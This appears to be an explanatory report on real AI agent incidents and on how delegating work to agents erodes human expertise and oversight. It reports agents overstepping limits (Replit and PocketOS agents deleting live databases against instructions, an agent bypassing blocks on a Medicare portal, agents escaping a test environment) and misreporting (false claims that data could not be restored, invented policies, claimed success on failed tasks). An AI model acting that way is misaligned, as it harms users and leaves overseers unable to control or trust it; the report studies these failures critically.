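Air Canada's chatbot could give customers information but could not approve refunds. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline didn't accept applications after a trip, and the chatbot had linked to a web page with the correct policy, according to the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

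Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the discount, and was still emailing the airline about it in February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" 89 days after the chatbot's answer, and only after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. The airline could correct the chatbot, but Moffatt had already flown at full price, and the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had an email support bot called Sam. In April 2025, Cursor began logging people out when they switched computers. When one user asked why, Sam replied that the product was "designed to work with one device per subscription", as eWeek reports. The user didn't suspect that Sam was a bot, and others on Reddit took the answer as confirmation of a new policy, according to CCStartup (2025).

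Customers exposed this mistake by complaining in public, and some threatened to cancel. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised, said there was no such policy and blamed the logouts partly on a bug, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The first user noticed the problem on a Monday and the apology was reported by Thursday, so discovery took three days at most. Cursor could easily withdraw the policy, but its users had already lost working time and the company some goodwill.

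Sam's answer also hid the bug, because Sam told the customer that the product was working as intended. A good support worker would have suspected a fault and told the engineers.

### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

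Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

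The ruling is a good guide to how a company's excuses might fare, but it has limits. It isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today points out. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether such terms could work. And the customer must have reasonably relied on the answer, which would be hard to show if a chatbot had offered a new car for a dollar.

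*A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all, so the case is weak evidence about the reliability of AI agents. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the point about liability much, because Rivers gave no weight to whether the wrong answer came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could access the app's live database because Replit then used the same database for development and for real customers. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent deleted the database anyway, including 1,206 records about executives.

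Lemkin discovered the loss himself. SaaStr doesn't say how long that took, but it was probably not long, because he was working intensively with the agent. The agent then told him, wrongly, that it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin posted soon afterwards that "the rollback did work", as quoted by LatestLY.

The Stack mocks Lemkin for taking the agent's word. The criticism is partly fair, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said customers could restore a project with one click. But a panicking customer is quite likely to ask the agent, and a less persistent one might have given up on data that could still be recovered. SaaStr suffered most of the harm, in lost time. Masad promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV, and Replit began separating live databases from development ones.

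PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

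Crane noticed quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data, its employee Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The rental firms, which had never chosen to use the agent, still lost a day.

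Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked why it did something can write a plausible explanation that doesn't describe the actual cause. The record of which commands the agent ran is much more reliable.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. These claims came from four unnamed people, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported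 that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change, although the company normally requires this.

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event was very limited and that no customers asked about it. It has also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence", so the dispute is about the cause, not about whether Amazon was using Kiro. Amazon did not say in its statement who noticed the fault or how quickly. It restored the service and presumably bore most of the cost. The public heard about the incident two months later.

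The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which a spokesperson told GeekWire happened in a part of Amazon outside the cloud business. There is no first-hand account of what an agent did there, so the outage can't support any conclusion about agents.

A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Amazon says only one of the outages involved AI. Having an engineer in charge of the action didn't prevent that outage, because the engineer believed and followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

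### Two breaches that OpenAI discovered late

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine. The agent got around blocks on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held no individual medical records. The dates below come from that article, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

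| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent first gained access | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI found the breach during a review | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency told Australia's cyber security authorities | 89 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach | 98 |

The Australian government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, and OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Nobody can undo access to a file, and the government has had to set up a task force and a forensic investigation.

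In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

These breaches are useful evidence about supervision, because a leading AI developer took a week in one case and almost eight weeks in the other to learn what its own agents had done. They provide little evidence about how well agents do a department's work, because neither agent was running a department.

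### What was quick to find and what was slow

| Case | What the agent was meant to do or could access | First to notice | Time to discovery | Could anyone undo it? | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Answer questions | Customer | 89 days | Only with money | Customer, then airline |
| Cursor | Answer support emails | Customers | Up to 3 days | Yes | Users and Cursor |
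| Replit | Change an app and its live database | The agent's user | Not published | Yes | SaaStr |
| Amazon | Make changes with an engineer's permissions | Not published | Not published | Yes, after 13 hours | Amazon |
| PocketOS | Work on a test environment, with a powerful token in reach | PocketOS's founder | Under 10 minutes | Yes, after more than 30 hours | Rental firms and PocketOS |
| Australian portal | Research public information | OpenAI | 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the government | No | Australian government |
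| Hugging Face | Stay inside a test environment | Hugging Face | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face, at least 7 for OpenAI | Unclear | Hugging Face |

PocketOS's missing database was easy to notice because the software stopped working. Air Canada's website and the Australian portal kept running, and the people responsible for them took months to learn of the mistakes. A support desk's mistakes will often be hard to notice in the same way. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the payment system still works and the customer may leave without complaining.

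False statements by agents delay discovery further, because they can satisfy the person who would otherwise have reported the problem. Cursor's bot gave a customer a reason to stop asking about a bug, and Replit's agent gave Lemkin a reason to stop trying to recover his data. Agents in Zapier's benchmark reported success in most of the tasks they failed. A company therefore needs to check the records directly rather than rely on the agent's account of them.

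Time to discovery also determines whether a mistake can still be undone. Railway used to carry out a program's deletion requests immediately, but now keeps the data for 48 hours. That is long enough to reverse a mistake someone notices in ten minutes, but not one that takes 54 days to find. A company should base the time limit for reversing each kind of action on how long that kind of mistake takes to notice. If it can't make the limit long enough, as with money sent abroad or a customer's private data, it has a good reason to require approval first.

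### Measuring time to discovery

Suppose a shop's support agent wrongly promises refunds to 20 of its 1,000 customers (2%) each month, and the shop honours the promises at $120 each. If the shop finds the mistake after three days, it will have paid about $240. If it takes 89 days at the same error rate, it will have paid about $7,100 to about 59 customers.

The shop could shorten that time by reading 50 random conversations a week. The chance that the sample includes a bad promise is about 64% in the first week and 87% within two weeks. Whoever reads them must know the refund rules well enough to recognise a bad promise, which gets harder once nobody at the company handles refunds.

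Published discovery times probably understate how long mistakes go unnoticed, because they leave out mistakes that nobody has found. They can also start too late. Air Canada's 89 days run from the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, but the chatbot may have given other customers the same answer for months before that.

The measured delay also depends on whose discovery a company counts. OpenAI could describe the Australian breach as taking 54 days to find, but the government couldn't start protecting itself until day 84. For a support desk, the equivalent of day 84 is the day affected customers learn they received a wrong answer. A company that corrects its agent without telling anyone may stop the mistake from spreading, but customers who already believe the answer will still act on it.

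### Were people to blame for the set-up?

Amazon argues that the same outage "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This argument has considerable merit. An agent without access to the live systems couldn't have deleted anything at Replit, PocketOS or Amazon, and all three cases led to tighter controls, such as Amazon's mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

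In the PocketOS case, Crane anticipated a similar defence. He had used one of the most expensive models available, with explicit safety rules, and he says Railway never warned him that a token for managing web addresses could also delete data. Railway replies that it offers narrower tokens, but admits that its design made the right choice unclear. PocketOS can reasonably share the blame with Railway, because it had stored the token where the agent could find it and Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

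But the agent can be at fault even if the set-up was too. A token in an unrelated file is a modest risk if only employees can reach it, because most would never go looking for it to fix a test environment. The risk is much larger with an agent that searches for any way to finish its task. Abdelwahab concedes this when he says that Railway designed its service for engineers and that the growing use of agents is straining the assumptions behind it.

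These failures happened despite explicit instructions. Lemkin told the agent repeatedly not to change anything, and PocketOS had rules against destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the software has to enforce them. The agent at Andon's Stockholm café impersonated an employee, promised to stop, and then impersonated another, which supports his view.

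The defence works least well against false statements. Cursor's bot needed only the ability to answer emails to invent a policy, and answering emails was its whole job, so narrower permissions wouldn't have stopped it. Cursor could have restricted the bot to approved answers or had staff read its replies, but either would have left it with less authority.

The defence is a problem for a company that wants full delegation, for a similar reason. If the remedy for every accident is to give the agent fewer permissions and have a person approve its actions, the accidents are an argument for delegating less. Some remedies avoid this problem, because an agent can run a department without the power to erase its backups, and a 48-hour delay on deletions takes away very little of its authority. But an agent needs the power to issue refunds to run a support desk, and it will sometimes issue the wrong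 ones.

### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Nobody outside the companies knows how many times agents have run with access to a database, so outsiders can't calculate how often those runs end in a deletion. The seven cases are compatible with one deletion in 10,000 runs, which would be alarming, or one in 100 million, which might be better than human engineers manage.

Even the number of failures is uncertain. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists at least two outages at Amazon's cloud business, but Amazon accepts only one. The monitor's AI-generated summaries can also go out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered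 all the data.

The number of reported incidents can rise even if agents aren't getting worse. If they double from 10 to 20 a year while runs grow from 1 million to 5 million, the rate falls from 10 to 4 per million runs. Reporting habits may also change, since journalists who have covered one deleted database will look for others.

The failures that become public aren't representative either. Lemkin and Crane both run companies and took their complaints to a large audience on social media. A customer who wrongly loses a $40 refund is much less likely to make the news, even if this happens thousands of times. Incident reports therefore probably overrepresent dramatic failures relative to small, repeated ones.

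Companies could provide much better evidence from their own records. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could support this claim about rates by publishing how many changes its engineers made with and without agents, and how many of each caused an outage. It could also report how risky the changes were, since engineers may give agents the easier work.

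## What happens when no human understands the system

After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, people at PocketOS and Railway still knew enough to rebuild the bookings and recover the data. A company that hands a whole department to agents may eventually employ nobody who could do that. Its agents would then have to repair every fault, including the ones they caused.

### How a department loses its knowledge

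Suppose an online shop hands its support desk to agents in January. One of its couriers marks parcels as delivered a day before they arrive, so customers lose a day of their 30-day return period. An agent notices the complaints and adds a day to the return deadline for that courier's parcels. The complaints stop, and the log now has the entry "return deadline +1 day, courier B".

By summer, the staff have stopped handling returns, so they no longer hear about couriers. The agents have made several hundred other small changes, mostly without recording why in the log. A supervisor still reviews the changes every Friday, but he hasn't settled a case himself since January. He can't judge most of the changes, so he approves nearly all of them. The two people who knew most about the courier take other jobs. The shop doesn't replace them, because the desk is running well.

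The following spring, the courier merges with a larger one, and both now appear in the shop's records under the same name, so the extra day applies to half the shop's parcels. Agents accept returns that the warehouse's software rejects as late, and customers who have sent their goods back don't get refunds. The agents remove the extra day, but the old complaints return, so they restore it. The right fix depends on which depots still mark parcels early, and the shop has no record of that. Anyone who remembered why the extra day was added would phone the courier to find out, and an agent could do the same if it knew there was something to ask.

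The example is invented, but there is evidence for several of the steps, and the theory behind them is more than 40 years old.

### Bainbridge on the operators who remain

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens to the operators of industrial plants after computers take over most of the control. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

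Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time just monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

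An operator who takes over from an automated system also has to catch up on the state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A support worker who takes over from an AI agent has a similar problem. Hundreds of customers may be halfway through a conversation, and she has to find out what the agent promised each of them.

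Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, that person is poorly placed to check the computer's decisions. *The ironies of human factors*, a later paper about Bainbridge's work, adds that unskilled people monitoring a system wouldn't know what to look for.

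Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. For example, an agent that gives a $10 credit to everyone who complains about a leaking kettle might keep customers satisfied for months while the shop goes on selling the kettle. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of supervisors who had once run the process by hand, which their successors would never have done. This is a good reason not to rely on a company's results from its first year of full delegation to predict how it will do in its fifth.

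Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't include faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies as well. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to a support desk. Much of it concerns physical timing and processes that can go wrong within minutes, whereas most customers can wait an hour for an answer. She also thought that a system should shut itself down where this is easy and cheap. A shop could suspend goodwill credits until somebody has looked into the problem, but it can't stop customers from writing in.

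### Naur on what the documents leave out

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he called their theory. Someone who has this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. He thought no document could fully supply these abilities.

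In one of his two cases, group A had written a good compiler and group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and written discussions of the design, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, although the documentation discussed them at length. These patches would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives.

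Other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

Group B was highly motivated and had the right information available, so more documentation might not have helped. That is a problem for companies that hope to preserve their knowledge by writing everything down, as the OpenAI team did for Codex.

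Naur said that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called recovering the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and recommended that a new team discard the program and solve the problem from scratch.

Naur's "strictly impossible" is too strong for his evidence, which consists of two cases from his own or his colleagues' experience. The claim may also be out of date. Replacing a program takes much less work now that agents can write a new one in days. An agent that could explain, justify and modify a program well would also have everything that a theory, in Naur's sense, gives a programmer, although he believed that only people could hold one. But the agents at Andon's shops forgot their own policies within months, and a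 supplier may replace the model behind a company's agents at any time.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) points out that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system; a team needs only enough shared understanding to change it safely and answer for it. Storey calls the erosion of this shared understanding cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. Practitioners in that study said they noticed the gap when they had to change or explain code. By this standard, the shop with the courier problem needed only one person who knew about early deliveries.

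### Experiments on people who code with AI

In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in early 2026, 52 mostly junior software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI (14 questions, according to DevClass, 2026). The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a company would need most if its staff had to take over from AI agents. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

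Anthropic also sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked. Combining its group averages gives a score of about 33% for the 12 who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and about 69% for the 12 who asked for explanations or about concepts. The second group scored slightly higher than the engineers without AI. This doesn't prove that asking questions helped, because more skilled engineers may ask more of them.

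In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code that an agent has written for them. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had a coding agent that edited their files directly, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

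The students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. After adjusting for the accuracy of the first version, the chatbot users did better.

Novices who used the agent also handed in games as accurate as the experts'. A manager who sees only finished work therefore can't tell which employees could take over from an agent.

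*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for full delegation. Its 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

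| Program | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15, but people took 30 seconds longer to find faults and missed more of them. The ten minutes saved are well worth the extra 30 seconds, unless the additional missed faults were serious.

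Under a ban on code review like StrongDM's, nobody has seen any of the code. Participants missed 33% of the faults in code they hadn't seen before, nearly three times the share they missed in their own. The comparison is rough because the unseen program had five faults and the others had four, the programs were tiny, and the participants knew there were faults to find. In a large live system, someone has to suspect a fault first, so the disadvantage of working with unseen code could be considerably greater.

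People were only partly aware of the difference. Right after programming, 18 of 33 rated their understanding of their two programs the same. Ten admitted checking the chatbot's code only superficially, including one who called it "a problem for my future self".

Other research suggests that the effect depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users improved more slowly when their practice followed a pattern that the researchers associate with AI use, but users linked to the rosters of elite competitions did not. The programmers chose how to practise, so the study can't show that AI caused the difference. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked.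 Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this study can't show that AI caused the difference either.

These studies make it fairly likely that people learn less about work they hand to AI, but they don't show how much knowledge a whole department loses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn but involve few people, while companies' usage data cover many people but don't measure what they learned.

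### Nineteen experienced doctors

Most of the coding experiments tested people on something new to them. A company that delegates a department starts with experts, who might keep their skills for longer. The best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the colon. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The researchers assessed how well the doctors did without AI by comparing unassisted examinations from before and after its introduction.

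Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's summary.

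Once the AI was in place, the centres randomly chose which examinations would use it, but the result depends on comparing two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to those. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload or other differences between the patients could still explain part of the fall. According to The Hospitalist, the rate dropped at all four centres, though by very different amounts. A purely local cause is therefore less likely.

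The study ended in March 2022, so the doctors had used the AI for only a few months. Such experienced doctors are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may have been looking less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts. Reduced attention might be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but either would harm a company whose agents had just failed.

The result applies only loosely to a support desk. Spotting a growth on a moving image differs greatly from deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a late return, and knowledge of a refund policy might last longer. But these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, including some without AI. Staff under full delegation would get no such practice, so they could lose more skill.

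### Explanations on demand

A supporter of full delegation could reply that people don't need to know all this if an agent can explain the system whenever they ask. An agent can read thousands of log entries in minutes, and it stays available when employees leave. In Anthropic's trial, the highest scores came from engineers who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the result. They averaged 86%, but there were only two of them.

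For this to work, the explanation has to be true, or its reader has to notice that it isn't.

An agent's explanation of what a system does is much easier to check than its explanation of why. If an agent reports that the shop gives one courier's customers an extra day to return items, anyone can enter a test return to confirm it. But if no one recorded the reason for the extra day, the agent has to guess, and a guess such as "to allow for weekend deliveries" can sound as convincing as the real reason.

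Agents often misreport their own work, as the Replit and Zapier cases showed. Having a second agent check the first one's account may not help much if both run on the same model, as the shop agent and its AI boss did in Project Vend. Balepur and colleagues list making summaries of agents' work more faithful as a problem for future research.

A company can make explanations easier to check by requiring agents to record a reason for each change when they make it, with links to the evidence. An entry reading "+1 day, because courier B marks parcels early, see these 14 complaints" could still be wrong, but a person could check it against the complaints. Bainbridge thought that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace where the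 computer went wrong.

The bigger difficulty is getting people to understand what they read. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study could see every change the agent made, along with a summary, and still understood their code poorly. The six who asked the agent to explain the project averaged about 64% on the questions, no better than the 65% for students who pasted in the task description. Students who approved changes one file at a time scored 78%, still below the average for students who had written their own code. These groups are small and some overlap, so the differences may be due to chance.

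Suppose an agent gives 100 explanations and ten are wrong. An experienced employee who notices eight of the errors will act on two wrong explanations, while a newcomer who notices only two will act on eight. The newcomer makes four times as many mistakes even though the agent is equally accurate in both cases. Explanations on demand are therefore most reliable for people who already know the system fairly well, and full delegation gradually removes those people.

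Before relying on staff to supervise agents by questioning them, a company could test whether staff can judge the answers. It could plant a fault in a copy of its system, then show staff the true cause and a false but fluent explanation. If staff can't tell which is which, they probably can't supervise the agents this way.

### Ford brings back experience and IBM hires beginners

Ford has spent three years restoring the kind of knowledge Naur described. It used its 350 veteran engineers to mentor younger staff and to fix quality problems that its automated systems couldn't solve, according to IBTimes UK. Much of the veterans' experience was undocumented, so it was missing from the training data for Ford's AI, Thubron reports. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, admitted that the company hadn't paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers.

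In June 2026, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a JD Power study of new-car quality, its best result in 16 years. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lower warranty and recall costs were contributing hundreds of millions of dollars. The veterans probably deserve some credit, but a carmaker changes many things in three years, and these reports don't separate their effects.

The Ford case is evidence that experienced people can know valuable things that a company's data leave out. It is only weak evidence of how full delegation would go, because Ford never handed its engineering department to agents. Ford was lucky that those people were still available. A company that tried to rehire support workers ten years after the last one left might find nobody.

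IBM is worried about where its future experts will come from. It plans to triple entry-level hiring across its US business in 2026, even though its AskHR assistant resolves 94% of routine human resources queries. People handle the other 6%, which include cases that call for ethical judgement. Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, told reporters that without such hiring there would be "no pipeline" in three to five years. According to Thubron, the new jobs will focus on human judgement, dealing with customers and overseeing AI.

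Departments that hire beginners still have to train them into experts. Suppose an HR desk receives 1,000 routine queries a week. A new employee would once have learned the job on the easiest ones, but now an AI assistant settles 940 and leaves her the hardest 60. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. To train new staff properly, the desk might have to give them some queries the AI could answer in seconds, which will look wasteful to anyone watching the budget.

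IBM's decision is good evidence that a company with heavily automated HR support takes the problem seriously. It does little to show that more hiring solves the problem, because IBM had only announced a plan, and the plan covers far more than the HR department.

### Two days without agents

Suppose the shop's agents fail on a Monday morning and stay down for two days. The desk receives 1,500 contacts a day. A trained worker can settle 40 a day, or 20 after a year without handling a case.

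| Who takes over | Contacts settled in two days | Customers still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trained staff in practice | 3,000 | 0 |
| 40 trained staff out of practice | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Four trained staff in practice | 320 | 2,680 |

The 40 trained staff can handle everything if they are in practice, but if they are out of practice, almost half the customers are still waiting on Tuesday night.

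With only four staff, a long queue would build up, but the agents could probably clear most of it within hours of coming back. The greater danger is to customers who can't wait, such as someone whose new kettle has just given her an electric shock. Suppose 75 of each day's 1,500 contacts are urgent. If it takes a minute to read each message and decide whether it's urgent, sorting them all takes 25 of the four workers' 32 hours. In the remaining seven hours they can settle about 35 urgent cases, fewer than half. A simple program that searches messages for words such as "burn" or "shock" would save much of the sorting time, and the shop could write one in advance.

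The example assumes somebody gets the agents working again by Wednesday. If the agents failed because of the merged courier, restarting them would bring back the same fault. Suppose each trained worker has a 10% chance of remembering why the extra day was there, independently of the others. The chance that at least one remembers is about 99% with 40 staff and 34% with four. If nobody remembers, the failure might last ten working days instead of two, and 13,400 customers would be waiting by the end.

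Keeping 40 people is still hard to justify on these numbers. At $50,000 each, the extra 36 would cost $1.8 million a year. If the agents fail once a year for two days, the shop would pay about $670 for each late answer it avoided, which is too much for a kettle shop, though a hospital might accept it.

A smaller team of 12 trained staff may be the best compromise. It would cost $400,000 a year more than a team of four, and would raise the chance that somebody remembers the courier from 34% to 72%. The staff could stay in practice by handling live cases for an hour a day, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. At five cases an hour each, they would settle 60 a day and leave the agents 96% of the work. The shop would still need a takeover drill to find out whether 12 people could keep the desk running.

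## How to test whether a department is ready

A takeover drill belongs near the end of a longer test. Before then, a company can compare agents with its staff on the same cases, at first without letting the agents act and later letting them act within limits that it gradually widens.

This example applies the whole procedure to the kettle shop, using invented numbers. Its support desk gets 1,500 contacts a day, or 375,000 in a year of 250 working days, and has 40 staff who cost $50,000 each. The shop wants agents to make most of the desk's decisions.

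The shop first decides which errors are serious and how often it could accept them. It counts paying a refund to the wrong person and showing one customer's details to another as serious, and sets a combined limit of 1 in 10,000 contacts. That limit allows about one serious error every seven working days. The shop wouldn't accept that rate for telling someone that a dangerous kettle is safe, so it sends every message about a burn or a shock to a person. It has to make these decisions before testing, because a manager who has just watched a trial go well will be tempted to call a serious error minor.

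| Step | Pass mark | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decision rights | All of 300 past cases fit a right on the list, with a known holder | Staff can't agree who may decide something, so people keep that right |
| 2. Replay past cases | Strict success in 90% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 80% of cases | Any serious error |
| 3. Shadow run | At most one serious error in 47,400 live cases | A second serious error |
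| 4. Random assignment | Problems stay solved nearly as often as with staff, at worst 2 percentage points less | Any serious error, or a gap of 5 points at the halfway check |
| 5. Four special tests | A separate mark for each | Any failed test |
| 6. Wider limits | The same marks on the newly delegated cases | Any serious error, after which the old limit returns |
| 7. Continued sampling | At most one serious error in a quarter's samples | A second one, after which the old limit returns |

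Stopping means finding the cause, fixing it and repeating the step with cases the agent hasn't seen.

### Decisions the law keeps for people

The shop's list includes refunds of various sizes, late returns, goodwill credits, pulling a product from sale, changing the returns policy, and disciplining staff. When the shop checks the list against 300 past cases, it finds 14 refunds that a warehouse manager approved by phone, although the written policy gives him no role. Before an agent takes over refunds, the shop has to decide whether he can keep approving them.

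Some decisions can't legally be left to an agent alone. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind it or other evidence such as witness interviews. The employer must also tell the worker in writing.

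The law doesn't define "primarily relies". Once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Attendance trackers and customer ratings can count as automated systems if they produce a score, so a cautious company would have a person check the evidence for every dismissal that software prompted. From July 2027, an employer that dismissed someone on an agent's recommendation, as Andon did on Luna's, would probably have to give the employee a written notice and a human review.

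California also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. From 1 January 2027, another new law will require employers to list the job functions being automated in notices of mass layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

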